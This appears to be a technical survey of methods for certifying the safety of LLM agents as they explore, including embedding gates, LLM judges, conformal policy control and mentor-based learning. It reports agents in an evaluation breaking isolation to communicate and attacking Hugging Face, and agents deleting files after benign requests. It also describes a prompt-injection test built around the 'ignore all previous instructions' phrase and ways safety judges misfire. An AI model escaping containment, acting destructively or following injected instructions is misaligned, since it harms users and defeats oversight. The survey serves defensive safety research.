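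The obvious way to measure the distance between texts is with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. Software usually compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed check that used this measure to decide whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The check missed all 56 changes that altered the meaning. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug", and the two versions had a similarity of 0.9608.

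These scores show that a Lipschitz certificate could achieve little with that embedding. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the distance between two texts is √(2(1 − cosine)). The most similar harmful change scored 0.9997, a distance of 0.024. If that change lowered safety from 1 to 0, the Lipschitz constant would have to be at least 41. With a safety limit of 0.5, the certificate would then cover only texts within 0.012 of a text whose safety value is 1. The closest of the 15 faithful rewrites was 0.118 away, about ten times too far. A smaller constant would certify more rewrites, but also some reversals.

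Other embeddings do better. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two strongest models placed a random paraphrase closer than a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time. Embeddings can therefore represent some of the difference, but a certificate needs every dangerous text to lie outside the certified distance. The deployed check still failed on separately written examples when it used the best of these models. The test sets were small and in English, so they give only indirect evidence about database commands. In a broader test of embeddings, *Sentence Smith* (2025) found that negating a sentence made the models err in 29% of cases.

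For commands, counting short sequences of words may work as well as using embeddings. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) found that simple word-counting models classified terminal commands as accurately as embedding models, which tended to obscure a short, decisive pattern inside a long command. A word-counting model would detect a missing WHERE, but it could miss the danger of `WHERE id > 0`, which also deletes every row if all the identifiers are positive.

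No embedding of the text alone can solve this problem in general, because the same text can do different amounts of damage. A command that deletes all closed orders might remove three test rows from one database and a company's whole sales history from another. Permission matters too. Li and Zhao argue that the harm lies in the relation between the authority an action uses and the authority the user granted, which the action's text does not contain. Deleting an account is fine if its owner asked for that, but harmful if the request came from a web page the agent read.

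An embedding could separate the two DELETE commands if it included their effects, such as the number of rows each would remove. Software can often count those rows before deleting anything. But the count alone would then distinguish the commands, and a plain limit on it would be simpler than a Gaussian process. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Kang and colleagues (2026) pursue the related idea of enforceable rules on data flows and sequences of tool calls.

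*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* avoids the regularity assumption, but it limits the rate of violations regardless of their severity. Under a 1% limit, ten violations in 1,000 trials are acceptable whether the agent wrongly deletes ten rows or ten tables.

### Who measures safety, and when?

Assumption 3 requires a safety reading after every trial. A drone's sensors can supply this reading, but an agent's would have to come from a program that inspects the result, a person, or a second language model that acts as a judge.

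A program is the most reliable way to measure harm that is easy to define, such as the number of deleted rows. People can judge more kinds of harm, but they are slow and may notice the damage late. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) gives safety-incident rates as an example of a measure that may arrive late and as a single number for many conversations. By then the agent may have made thousands more calls, and the total does not show which calls did the damage.

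A judge model can rate each call before it runs, but it predicts harm rather than measuring it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested eleven judges on steps already labeled safe or unsafe. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 98% of unsafe steps when the danger came from malicious instructions hidden in data the agent had read. When the user's own request was malicious, it caught 83% of unsafe steps and blocked 17% of safe ones.

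Repeating the judgment would not average these errors away. When the researchers added only blank space to the end of each action in the harder test, 2.8% of Gemini's verdicts changed, so most of its mistakes must have stayed the same. The proofs allow for random noise, but a judge that consistently approves the same harmful call is biased. LoSBO's guarantee allows for bias if the user can bound the largest possible error, E. But if a verdict is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, a single wrong verdict makes E equal to 1. Subtracting E from the highest possible reading, 1, leaves 0, so LoSBO cannot certify any action when the safety limit is above 0.

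Some judges also react to how the agent writes an action. In one test, four of the five specialised judges blocked safe steps 21 to 47 percentage points more often when the same calls appeared as shell commands. The general-purpose models from leading companies were also tested, and their rates barely changed. A 40-line program removed this effect in the study by converting the rewritten calls back to their original form, but it can't do that for arbitrary code. Most of the added errors were false alarms, which would make an agent more cautious rather than directly less safe.

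### An environment that changes

Assumption 4 requires the safety function to stay the same during learning. For an agent, much of what determines the outcome comes from outside the model. The framework by Lin, Suri and colleagues, called BOA, makes this explicit. It represents an agent's possible runs as a tree in which text from the model alternates with responses from the environment. BOA searches the tree and calculates a safety score:

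S = (total probability of the safe runs) / (total probability of all runs considered)

BOA considers only runs whose probability is not too far below that of a typical run of the same length. If an agent writes a harmless command with probability 0.9 and a destructive one with probability 0.1, and both pass this cutoff, the score is 0.9. The probabilities come only from the model's own tokens, because BOA treats the environment's response as fixed once the model has made its tool call.

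One experiment shows how much those responses matter. In seven test cases, the agent received tool results containing malicious instructions. When the researchers removed one phrase from these instructions, an order to ignore all previous instructions, the average safety score of Qwen2.5 14B fell from 0.423 to 0.086, and the scores of the other three models fell too. The researchers suggest that the phrase helped the models recognise an attack. The models and the users' requests were the same in both versions, so a safety value measured with one set of tool results may be far too high for another.

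With enough computing time, BOA can establish that no unsafe run remains above its probability cutoff. This is a kind of certificate, but it assumes that the judge is right and that the real environment responds like the test environment. BOA finds unsafe runs by letting the agent carry them out in the test environment, while safe exploration is meant to avoid such runs in the real one.

The agent's own behaviour can also drift. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, tested seven models after zero to twenty ordinary tasks in the same session. Safety improved by 9% to 52% as the number of earlier tasks increased. If the algorithm chooses between prompts or policies, a safety rate measured late in one session would be too optimistic for the first task of the next. Session length could become another input to the algorithm's model, as the drone's speed did, but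 only if someone knows that it affects safety.

Even a software setting can change the safety function. In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) tested database code written by ten language models, crashing it before each write. In one example, the code credits a customer with a refund and then marks the order as refunded. By default, Python's database library groups the two changes, so a crash between them cancels both. In autocommit mode, the credit survives the crash, and running the code again refunds the customer a second time.

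None of the 1,092 working solutions left the data half-updated in the default mode, but 54% of them did in autocommit mode. Both modes are common, and the default will change again, according to Python's documentation. A library update could therefore invalidate a certificate even if the agent and the text it writes stay the same. Deleting old data can help when a system drifts gradually, but it does not protect the first trial after a sudden change.

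### Actions that nobody can undo

Assumption 5 can hold in a carefully designed test environment. Mahmud and colleagues gave every run its own temporary folder and the same simulated starting time, because some solutions' behavior depended on the clock. When they repeated the whole study, all 202,401 crash tests had the same outcomes as before. An agent that works on a copy of a database can likewise start each trial from the same saved state.

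Undoing actions is harder in the real world, where rolling back a database does not recall an email that has been sent. An agent can also destroy data while following a harmless request. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) found that phrases such as "clean up" or "only the final version" led agents to delete or overwrite original files. This pattern accounted for 31 (35.6%) of the cases the study classified.

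*POLAR* (2026) applies a rule like SafeMDP's returnability check to tool calls. People write a table of which actions can reverse which others, and the software blocks any call without an acceptable way to undo it. In a simulated airline service, this raised the average reward for four of the six agents tested. But SafeMDP's proof assumes the algorithm knows where each action leads, and *POLAR*'s table can contain mistakes. Reversing an action also doesn't always reverse its consequences, because someone may already have read a record or relied on a booking.

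Testing on a copy is the best way to deal with irreversible effects, as long as the effects stay inside the copy. That condition failed in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate.

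### The best case for transfer

The most promising way to recover regularity is to explore something simpler than individual strings. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (March 2026), Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues have the agent write a short plan in plain language before each action. They sample the plan with more randomness than the action. During training, they also show the agent some earlier plans and tell it to improve on the ones that failed.

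Varying the agent's plan works because varying the action directly often changes nothing important. In one phone task, the agent needed to open a menu to change a file's extension. Ordinary sampling produced taps at slightly different points on the name field, while different plans led to taps on different controls, including the right one. On hard programming problems, the original model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. The trained agent solved an average of 73% with one attempt at each, compared with 64% for the best alternative. It also did better on unseen tasks in all four test environments, which covered phone control, household robotics, programming and tool use.

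These results suggest that useful exploration can take place in a much smaller space than the set of all strings. They don't show that safety varies smoothly in that space. The environments were simulated, failures did no harm, and the method has no safety limit or certificate. A plan to "tidy up the orders table" could lead the agent to archive old rows or delete them all. To certify the plan, an algorithm would have to show that every command the model might write under it is safe, or else limit only the average harm.

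Prompt optimisation comes closer to the mathematics of safe exploration. InstructZero, a method described in *DRO-InstructZero* (2025), searches over short vectors. As in REMBO, a matrix converts each vector into a longer one, which a language model turns into a written instruction. A Gaussian process predicts how well each instruction will perform. Its kernel combines the distance between the short vectors with the similarity of the instructions. This shows that a Gaussian process can guide a search over text, but the method tries whichever prompt looks most promising without checking whether the prompt is safe.

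*TextBO* (2025) proves that its prompt revisions move in the same direction as an optimistic search in an embedding space. Such a search favours prompts with a high upper bound, so the theorem supports efficient search but does not guarantee that trials are safe.

ReElicit, a method from Lin, Letham and colleagues, replaces a fixed embedding with ratings from a language model. The model proposes a few features that seem to matter, such as how strictly a prompt controls the answer's format, and rates every prompt on each. ReElicit then uses a Gaussian process to choose target ratings, and the language model writes prompts to match them. With 30 evaluations per task, ReElicit was best or statistically tied for best on all ten benchmark tasks.

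Their theorem is more like a safety proof than the others are. It assumes that performance, as a function of some ideal set of features, has an RKHS norm of at most B. If the chosen features misplace each prompt by at most η, they add an error of at most B·L·η to predicted performance, where L bounds how fast the kernel's representation changes with the features. The theorem uses this to bound how much worse the chosen prompt can be than the best one.

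The same error bound could in principle support a safety certificate if used as the model error m in Bogunovic and Krause's proposed repair. With B = L = 1, an η of 0.05 and noise of 0.05, it would add 5.5 to the confidence multiplier after 30 trials. That is a manageable increase, but nobody can measure η because the ideal features are unknown. The experiments also measured benchmark accuracy, not safety.

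Some prompt-selection methods certify the prompts they return, but not the trials used to choose them. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) takes a fixed list of prompts and returns those whose risk is below a chosen limit with high probability. It needs examples that are independent and representative of later use. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) extends this approach to prompts that an algorithm writes during the search. Because each new prompt depends on earlier results, the method restricts access to the test examples so that the search can't fit them.

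Such a certificate scales well because the number of examples it needs grows slowly with the number of possible prompts. In a simple version, if a fixed prompt makes no errors on 299 independent examples, its error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Choosing the prompt from 100 candidates raises the required number of examples to 757, and choosing from all 10⁵³⁰ strings would raise it only to about 122,000, without any kernel or embedding.

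However, the certificate limits only the average error rate of the final prompt. The search can try terrible prompts along the way because it runs on examples that people have already collected and labelled. An agent that learns while doing real work needs a limit that also holds during the search. Bounds based on likelihood ratios aim to provide such a limit for a whole policy.

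## Can a bound on the whole policy replace a certificate for each action?

SafeOpt guarantees that no single trial will break the limit. A weaker guarantee is that harm will stay rare on average over everything an agent does. This weaker guarantee applies to the agent's policy, which is the rule it uses, often with some randomness, to choose an action in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every text it could write.

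In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start from an existing safe policy and ask how far a newly trained policy may depart from it. Their algorithm needs records of what the safe policy did and a risk tolerance α, the average loss the user accepts.

### Reusing the safe policy's records

Suppose an agent can handle a request with either a routine command or an ambitious one. The safe policy picks the ambitious command 5% of the time, and the new policy picks it 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio, which is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the safe policy, is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 for the ambitious command and 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21 for the routine one. If the ambitious command does harm one time in ten and the routine one never does, the risk of harm is 0.5% under the safe policy and 8% under the new one.

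The user can estimate the 8% without ever running the new policy. The safe policy's records already contain some ambitious commands, and the estimate counts each of them 16 times:

risk of the new policy = average, over the safe policy's actions, of (likelihood ratio × loss)

The loss here is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, but it can be any number from 0 to a known maximum B.

If we estimate the risk of many candidate policies this way and deploy the least conservative one that looks safe, our choice will favour policies whose risk we underestimated by chance. If 100 policies all had a true risk of 6%, and we tested each on a separate set of 200 examples, the lowest estimate would probably be 2% to 3%.

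Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, deals with this problem when the user chooses a single setting, such as a cutoff. It adds an imaginary example with the worst possible loss. With 99 real examples, a maximum loss of 1 and α = 5%, the observed losses may add up to at most 4, because (4 + 1) / 100 = 5%. The expected loss on the next example is then at most α. This guarantee requires that the examples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, and that a more cautious setting never increases the loss.

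Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, points out that the original method can fail arbitrarily badly when more caution sometimes increases the loss. The paper's new guarantees depend on how much the chosen setting changes when one example changes. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, give a bound on the excess risk when choosing among m settings using n examples, on the order of √(ln m / n). If the constant is one, the bound is about 7 percentage points for 200 settings and 1,000 examples.

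Policy control has the same difficulty. A more cautious policy is usually safer, but the new policy may have learned to avoid some of the old one's mistakes, so risk doesn't necessarily rise steadily as the agent moves from the old policy towards the new one.

### Clipping the new policy

The algorithm limits how much more probable the new policy can make any action.

1. Run the safe policy and record each action and its loss. Set some of the records aside for calibration.
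2. Train the new policy in any way, using the other records.
3. For a threshold c, define a clipped policy that gives each action a probability proportional to the smaller of its new probability and c times its safe probability.
4. Give each calibration record a weight wᵢ, the ratio of its clipped probability to its safe probability. Add an imaginary next action with the worst loss B and the largest weight that any action could have, w_max. The adjusted risk is (Σ wᵢLᵢ + w_max·B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max).
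5. Start with the smallest c and raise it until the adjusted risk exceeds α. Keep the last value that passed.
6. To act, draft an action from the new policy and accept it with probability c × (safe probability) / (new probability), or always if that number is above 1. After a rejection, draft again.

In the example, c = 4 makes the two commands equally likely, and the true risk is then 5%. With α = 5% and unlimited records, the algorithm would choose c = 4. With 1,000 records, including 50 ambitious commands of which 5 did harm, the imaginary action lowers c to about 2.9, and the agent uses the ambitious command 42% of the time. With 200 records in the same proportions, c falls to 1.4 and the share to 26%.

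At c = 2.9, the agent accepts every routine draft and 18% of the ambitious ones, so it needs about three drafts per action. The rejected drafts use computing time but do no harm, because the agent never runs them. The user can change α later without retraining either policy.

### The theorem and its stability term

The guarantee for the next action is

E[loss] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

The theorem assumes that the safe policy's expected loss is at most α and that losses lie between 0 and B. Each policy must give nonzero probability to every action the other could take, and at least the lowest threshold must pass the test in step 5.

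The stability term ε is the average relative change in the chosen threshold when a different record is left out of the calculation. For α = 5% and B = 1, an ε of 1% gives a limit of 5.95%, and an ε of 10% gives 14.5%. The limit is close to α only if no single record has much influence on c.

The proof compares the algorithm with an imaginary version that already has the result of the next action. That version could choose the threshold c so that the weighted average loss, including the next one, is at most α. The real algorithm uses the worst possible loss instead, so its c is never higher. A lower threshold is not always safer, so this comparison alone does not prove a limit of exactly α. The proof also has to bound how far apart the two thresholds can be, and ε comes from that bound.

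### Why it needs no distance between actions

This argument doesn't rely on similar actions being similarly safe. It depends only on how probable each policy makes an action and what happened when the safe policy took it, so it doesn't matter how close the two DELETE commands from the previous section are in an embedding. The user therefore doesn't need a kernel, a norm bound or a Lipschitz constant, and the safety function can be discontinuous anywhere.

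The proof does need the policy to be smooth. Raising c by 1% can change the probability of any action by at most 1%. This limit follows from the clipping rule, so the user doesn't have to guess anything about the environment.

Clipping also limits the probability of every action, including those missing from the records. If the agent accepts a share ψ of the new policy's drafts, no action can be more than c/ψ times as probable as under the safe policy. In the example, c/ψ is 2.9 / 0.345, or 8.4. If the safe policy deletes a whole table once in a million actions, the clipped policy does so at most 8.4 times in a million.

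This limit also restricts exploration, because an agent can't discover a useful command in one round if the safe policy almost never writes it. Prinster and colleagues let the previous round's clipped policy serve as the new reference, so behaviour can move further over several rounds.

### What the experiments test

The medical question-answering experiment tests the underlying statistics but does not control a policy. It used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to nearly 5,000 medical questions, which GPT-4o had split into separate claims. A generalised form of conformal risk control chose a confidence cutoff and removed the claims below it. A stricter cutoff can raise the share of false claims among those that remain, for example by removing two true claims and leaving a false one. Across targets from 0.5% to 10%, the method kept this share at or below the target and retained at least as many true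 claims as two alternatives. GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers, so the results depend on how accurate its judgments were.

In the second experiment, a policy chose which records to label to train a prediction model. The three data sets covered robot arms, aerofoil noise and medical spending. Prinster and colleagues marked unusual records as likely to be infeasible, so the limit conflicted with the policy's preference for uncertain records. With a tolerance of 20%, the clipped policy kept the infeasible share at the target while prediction errors fell, in some cases below their level without control. The experiment tests whether the method can handle a policy that depends on its own earlier data, though the policy made only ten choices per run from a fixed pool.

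The sequence experiment is the closest to a language agent. A model with 14 million parameters wrote sequences of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, which allows about 10⁴⁸ sequences. The task imitates protein design. A sequence is infeasible if it contains a forbidden pair of neighbouring tokens. The team retrained the model over 20 rounds with a method known to produce many infeasible sequences.

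Without control, more than 80% of the model's outputs became infeasible. The clipped policies followed the chosen tolerance and still improved their scores. At tolerances above 0.6, they did slightly better than the uncontrolled policy, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations. So policy control can work in a space far too large for any grid. But a tolerance of 0.6 allows 60% of outputs to fail, which is reasonable when a failure wastes a laboratory test but not when it deletes someone's data.

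Another test, with two continuous parameters, compared the method with an ordinary constrained optimiser. At three settings of the optimiser's randomness, clipping kept violations well below the 40% tolerance, while the optimiser alone exceeded it. Performance was similar or slightly better with clipping.

### What happens with longer text

The likelihood ratio of a text is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the new policy makes every token 5% more probable, the ratio is 1.05³² ≈ 4.8 for the 32 tokens of the sequence experiment, but about 10²¹ for 1,000 tokens. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) gives the general result that if the logarithm of each token's ratio lies between −L and L, the product for T tokens can be anywhere from e^(−LT) to e^(LT).

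In practice, some tokens become more probable and others less. Suppose that in text from the safe policy, each token's ratio is equally likely to be a fixed percentage above or below 1. The weights then average 1 but become more uneven as the text gets longer. The last two columns show roughly how many weighted records provide as much information as one unweighted record.

| Tokens | Ratio if every token's ratio is 1.05 | Records needed, 5% up or down | Records needed, 20% up or down |
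|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 130 | 1.3 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 10²¹ | 12 | 10¹⁷ |
| 10,000 | 10²¹² | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁷⁰ |

Language model training has the same problem. *VESPO* (2026) states that the variance of these weights grows exponentially with length, which makes plain reweighting impractical. Some training methods replace the product with its geometric mean, which would be 1.05 at every length in the first example. The geometric mean makes training more stable, but it can't be used to estimate risk, because the formula for the new policy's risk holds only with the product itself.

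Large weights don't invalidate the guarantee, but they force the threshold down. Even if none of the n records shows any harm, the imaginary action alone must not push the adjusted risk above α. With B = 1 and weights that average 1, this requires

w_max ≤ α·n / (1 − α)

For 1,000 records and α = 1%, the largest weight can be about 10, so the clipped policy can make any text at most about ten times as probable as it was under the safe policy. Drawing ten texts from the safe policy and keeping the one the new policy ranks highest allows about the same change. Over a 1,000-token text, a factor of 10 allows an average ratio of only 1.0023 per token. A million records raise the cap to about 10,000, but the average ratio per token only to 1.0093.

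The method therefore becomes conservative for long outputs, though for a different reason than SafeOpt. A short tool call may still leave useful room for change, but many agents write long reasoning before each call, and the ratio for the whole output has to include that reasoning.

Small numerical errors also compound. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that one piece of software typically generates a model's responses while another trains it, and that the two can compute different probabilities for the same token. If the probabilities differed by 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, the ratio would change by a factor of 2.7 over 1,000 tokens.

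### A small risk, repeated many times

Like the per-trial limits in earlier sections, an average failure limit of 1% per action lets risk add up over a long task. At that rate, if failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If failures cluster, fewer tasks contain one, but the expected number is still one per 100 steps.

Keeping the risk of a whole 100-step task below 1% would require a tolerance of about 0.01% per step. By the formula above, approving even the safe policy itself would take about 10,000 harmless records, and allowing weights of up to 10 would take about 100,000.

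Another approach is to treat the whole task as a single action. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) calibrates on complete runs of tool use, so the steps within a run may depend on one another as long as the runs are exchangeable. Its risk measure also accounts for how moderate risks add up. For example, ten steps with a 5% risk each give a run a risk of about 40%.

Applying policy control to whole runs creates two difficulties. The likelihood ratio has to cover all the text the agent writes during the run, which can easily be 10,000 tokens. The agent also can't reject a run after its tool calls have had irreversible effects, so step 6 works only if the run takes place in a copy of the environment.

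Clipping each call separately avoids both difficulties but weakens the proof. The theorem assumes that the distribution of situations, or contexts, stays the same. But an agent's next situation depends on what it has just done, so a new policy changes the situations as well as the choices. None of the experiments involved an agent that makes a series of tool calls, so they don't show how much this matters.

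### Averages, changing contexts and approximate weights

Prinster and colleagues describe their guarantee as an average over contexts and over the records that happened to be available for calibration. They note that it gives less assurance about a particular action in a particular context. Suppose 2% of an agent's tasks involve payments, half of those go wrong, and everything else goes well. The average risk is 1%, which meets a 1% tolerance even though the agent is too unreliable to handle payments.

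Something similar can happen inside a single tool call. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that untrusted text may reasonably influence the body of an email but should never determine its recipient. If recipients are a small part of the data, the many harmless fields can hide dangerous errors in the recipient field. The paper's method gives each type of field its own threshold and risk budget, and groups the rarest types together. However, each type then needs enough examples of its own.

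The context distribution can also change after calibration, such as when an agent gets new users or when web pages start to contain malicious instructions. Weighting the agent's own choices cannot correct for this, because the change comes from outside the policy, so the operator has to recalibrate or accept a larger risk.

The experiments also use approximate weights, while the theorem assumes exact ones. After several rounds, computing an exact weight requires summing over every possible order of the past actions, and 20 actions have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past actions as independent draws from a mixture of the earlier policies. They also estimate the largest possible weight from a sample, which could miss a rare action with a larger weight. Their results support the approximation in short runs at fairly loose tolerances.

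### Reacting to violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* introduces Safe-BOCP, which also controls the violation rate without regularity assumptions. Safe-BOCP responds to violations as they occur, whereas policy control sets its limit before the new policy acts.

If safety readings are exact, the algorithm's limit on violations holds in every run, not only on average. For example, a tolerance of 1% over 100 trials allows one violation, after which the algorithm must stay with the safe seed. If readings are noisy, the algorithm counts any reading without a sufficient margin as a violation, and the limit then holds with a chosen probability. For 25 trials, a probability of 90% and Gaussian noise, the margin is about 2.6 times the noise's standard deviation.

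In a one-parameter test with a deliberately wrong kernel and a 30% limit on the violation rate, SafeOpt exceeded the limit for part of the run. Safe-BOCP stayed within it and reached 97.5% of the best value, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt.

Safe-BOCP still uses a Gaussian process to decide which actions look promising. For text, a poor kernel would waste trials and use up the permitted violations, although it couldn't cause violations to exceed the limit. Safe-BOCP also needs a safety reading after each trial, whereas policy control allows slow judgments about the safe policy's records, as long as they arrive before calibration.

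The 2026 follow-up, *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, defines a policy as safe if it performs worse than an existing policy by no more than a set margin. When a patient receives a new drug, nobody observes what the standard treatment would have achieved. The method uses earlier data to estimate an upper bound for that missing outcome, and lowers the permitted violation rate to allow for errors in the bound. The same definition could suit an updated agent, because its users may care most about whether it causes more harm than the previous version.

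### Certifying an action in every plausible situation

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) keeps a certificate for each action but replaces similarity between actions with a list of possible situations, called worlds. This addresses the problem that the same command can be harmless in one place and destructive in another.

For example, an agent has recorded in memory that a folder holds temporary files, but someone may since have replaced the folder with a link to shared results. SafeCommit lists both possibilities and scores how badly each fits the evidence. It keeps those that score below a cutoff, which it calibrates on past cases where the truth is known. The agent may delete the folder only if deletion is safe under every remaining possibility. Otherwise it runs a harmless check, such as looking up who owns the folder, or leaves the decision to a person.

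If the true world stays on the list with probability at least 1 − α, the chance of an unsafe certified action is at most α. If there is also a probability m that the agent fails to think of the true world, the bound rises to α + m. Calibration can't reduce m, because it only filters worlds that are already on the list.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the method in a simulator with three to six worlds and three possible actions per task. The table shows results for α = 5%.

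| Method | Tasks ending in an unsafe action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible world | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Check one random world, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% |
| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% |

The checks made the method useful, because the certificate alone blocked more than half of the tasks. When the simulator left the true world off the list in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%.

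Akewar and Ranjan caution that this controlled test is not evidence that deployed agents would achieve similar figures. The simulator supplied the list of worlds, its checks were always correct, and hand-written rules specified which actions were safe in each world. A real agent would have to build the list from messy records, and someone would have to write and maintain the rules.

They also warn that calibrating each decision does not automatically give a tight guarantee for a long task.

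## Can an agent avoid dangerous trials by asking for help?

SafeCommit leaves a decision to a person when its checks can't determine whether an action is safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives a safety proof that relies on an agent's ability to ask a mentor, such as a human supervisor, what to do. By asking, the agent can learn which actions to avoid without trying them.

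### A chance of catastrophe in every round

In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do and the agent copies it. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, and μ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids one in situation x, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise its chance of getting through all T rounds without one, which is the product μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T.

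Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The goal is for both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. The added risk over the whole run must therefore also approach zero, which is much stricter than the limits on average harm in policy control.

The agent never observes μ, since people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. To let an answer carry over from one situation to another, Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation:

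|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x. With L = 1, copying the mentor's action from a situation 0.01 away adds at most one percentage point to the risk in that round.

### Why a mentor is not enough

Plaut and colleagues first prove a negative result. In their example, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. The range is divided into f equal sections, and a separate coin toss for each section decides which action is perfectly safe there. The other action is safe at the section's edges, but its risk rises to L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the perfectly safe action can change from one section to the next without breaking local generalisation. Since the coin tosses are separate, an answer in one section gives no information about any other.

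With L = 1, a million rounds, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections, at least 9,000 sections never get an answer. The agent has to guess in those sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, with an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000 each. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or roughly 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would avoid it with certainty.

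For the general proof, the number of sections, f, has to grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If there were as many sections as rounds, each mistake would carry so little risk that an agent with L = 1 would still survive at least 61% of the time. A suitable f exists whenever the ratio of questions to rounds approaches zero as T grows, and the worst-case regret then approaches 1, even if the agent knows L and every situation in advance.

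### Mentors that an agent can learn to imitate

In this construction, the mentor's policy switches between actions more often as T grows. The positive result excludes such mentors by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is learnable in standard online learning, where a learner predicts an answer in each round and then sees the correct one.

The Littlestone dimension, a measure of learnability, equals the smallest worst-case number of mistakes that any learner can achieve (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2024). For 1,000 candidate policies with two actions, it is at most 9, because a learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates eliminates at least half of them with every mistake.

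Even a simple class can have an infinite Littlestone dimension. Suppose the mentor approves every refund below a fixed amount that the agent doesn't know. If amounts can be any real number, an adversary can always pick a refund between the largest approved and the smallest rejected so far, and can therefore keep forcing mistakes indefinitely.

The theorem covers such classes under a second condition. The VC dimension, the largest number of situations on which the class contains every combination of answers, must be finite. For the refund rule it is 1, because no threshold approves the larger of two refunds and rejects the smaller. Situations must also be spread out enough that an adversary can't keep aiming at the threshold. Plaut and colleagues left open whether a finite VC dimension is enough against an unrestricted adversary. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu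 and Blanchard, 2026) studies an intermediate case for ordinary prediction, where an adversary inserts examples into a random stream and the learner may abstain.

### Act when familiar, ask when not

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a distance check.

1. The learner proposes an action based on the mentor's past answers.
2. The agent finds the nearest stored situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
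3. If the distance is more than ε, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. In a random share of rounds, the agent also asks so that the learner can keep improving.

The learner limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the added risk of each one to L·ε. Twenty mistakes with L = 1 and ε = 0.001 would add at most 2 percentage points in total. The agent doesn't need to know L.

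A smaller ε makes each mistake safer but requires more questions. If n numbers describe a situation, covering the space of situations takes on the order of 1/εⁿ answers. The 2024 proof limits the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question to a multiple of T^(−1/(4n+2)). *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) improves this to T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table omits logarithms and sets all other factors to one.

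| n | Questions in a million rounds, 2024 bound | Questions in a million rounds, 2025 bound | Rounds until the 2025 bound falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.2% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 97% | 93% | 10²⁰² |

In the 2025 version, the bound on added risk also shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), but it contains further factors of L, ln T and the learnability dimension. If L and the learnability dimension are both 1, then after a million rounds the bound is 44% for n = 1. For n = 10 it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

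Plaut and colleagues describe their rates as "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They also note that a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent for regret, even though it assumes that every error is recoverable. The exponential scaling therefore seems to come from learning by similarity, as in ordinary exploration, rather than from the danger.

### Errors with no way back

The 2024 theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it misses the harm from an action that leads to a worse situation. Suppose one action leads permanently to a state with a reward of 1 per step, and another to a state with no reward. An agent that chose the second would still match the mentor in every later round, because no action in that state makes any difference.

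The 2025 paper therefore lets the mentor and the agent run separately from the same start and compares their total rewards. Its proof has three stages:

- **From full feedback to occasional questions.** A learner that normally sees every correct answer can instead ask at random in k of T rounds on average. Its bound on mistakes grows by a factor of at most T/k.
- **From few mistakes to little added risk.** The distance check limits the risk of each mistake, as before.
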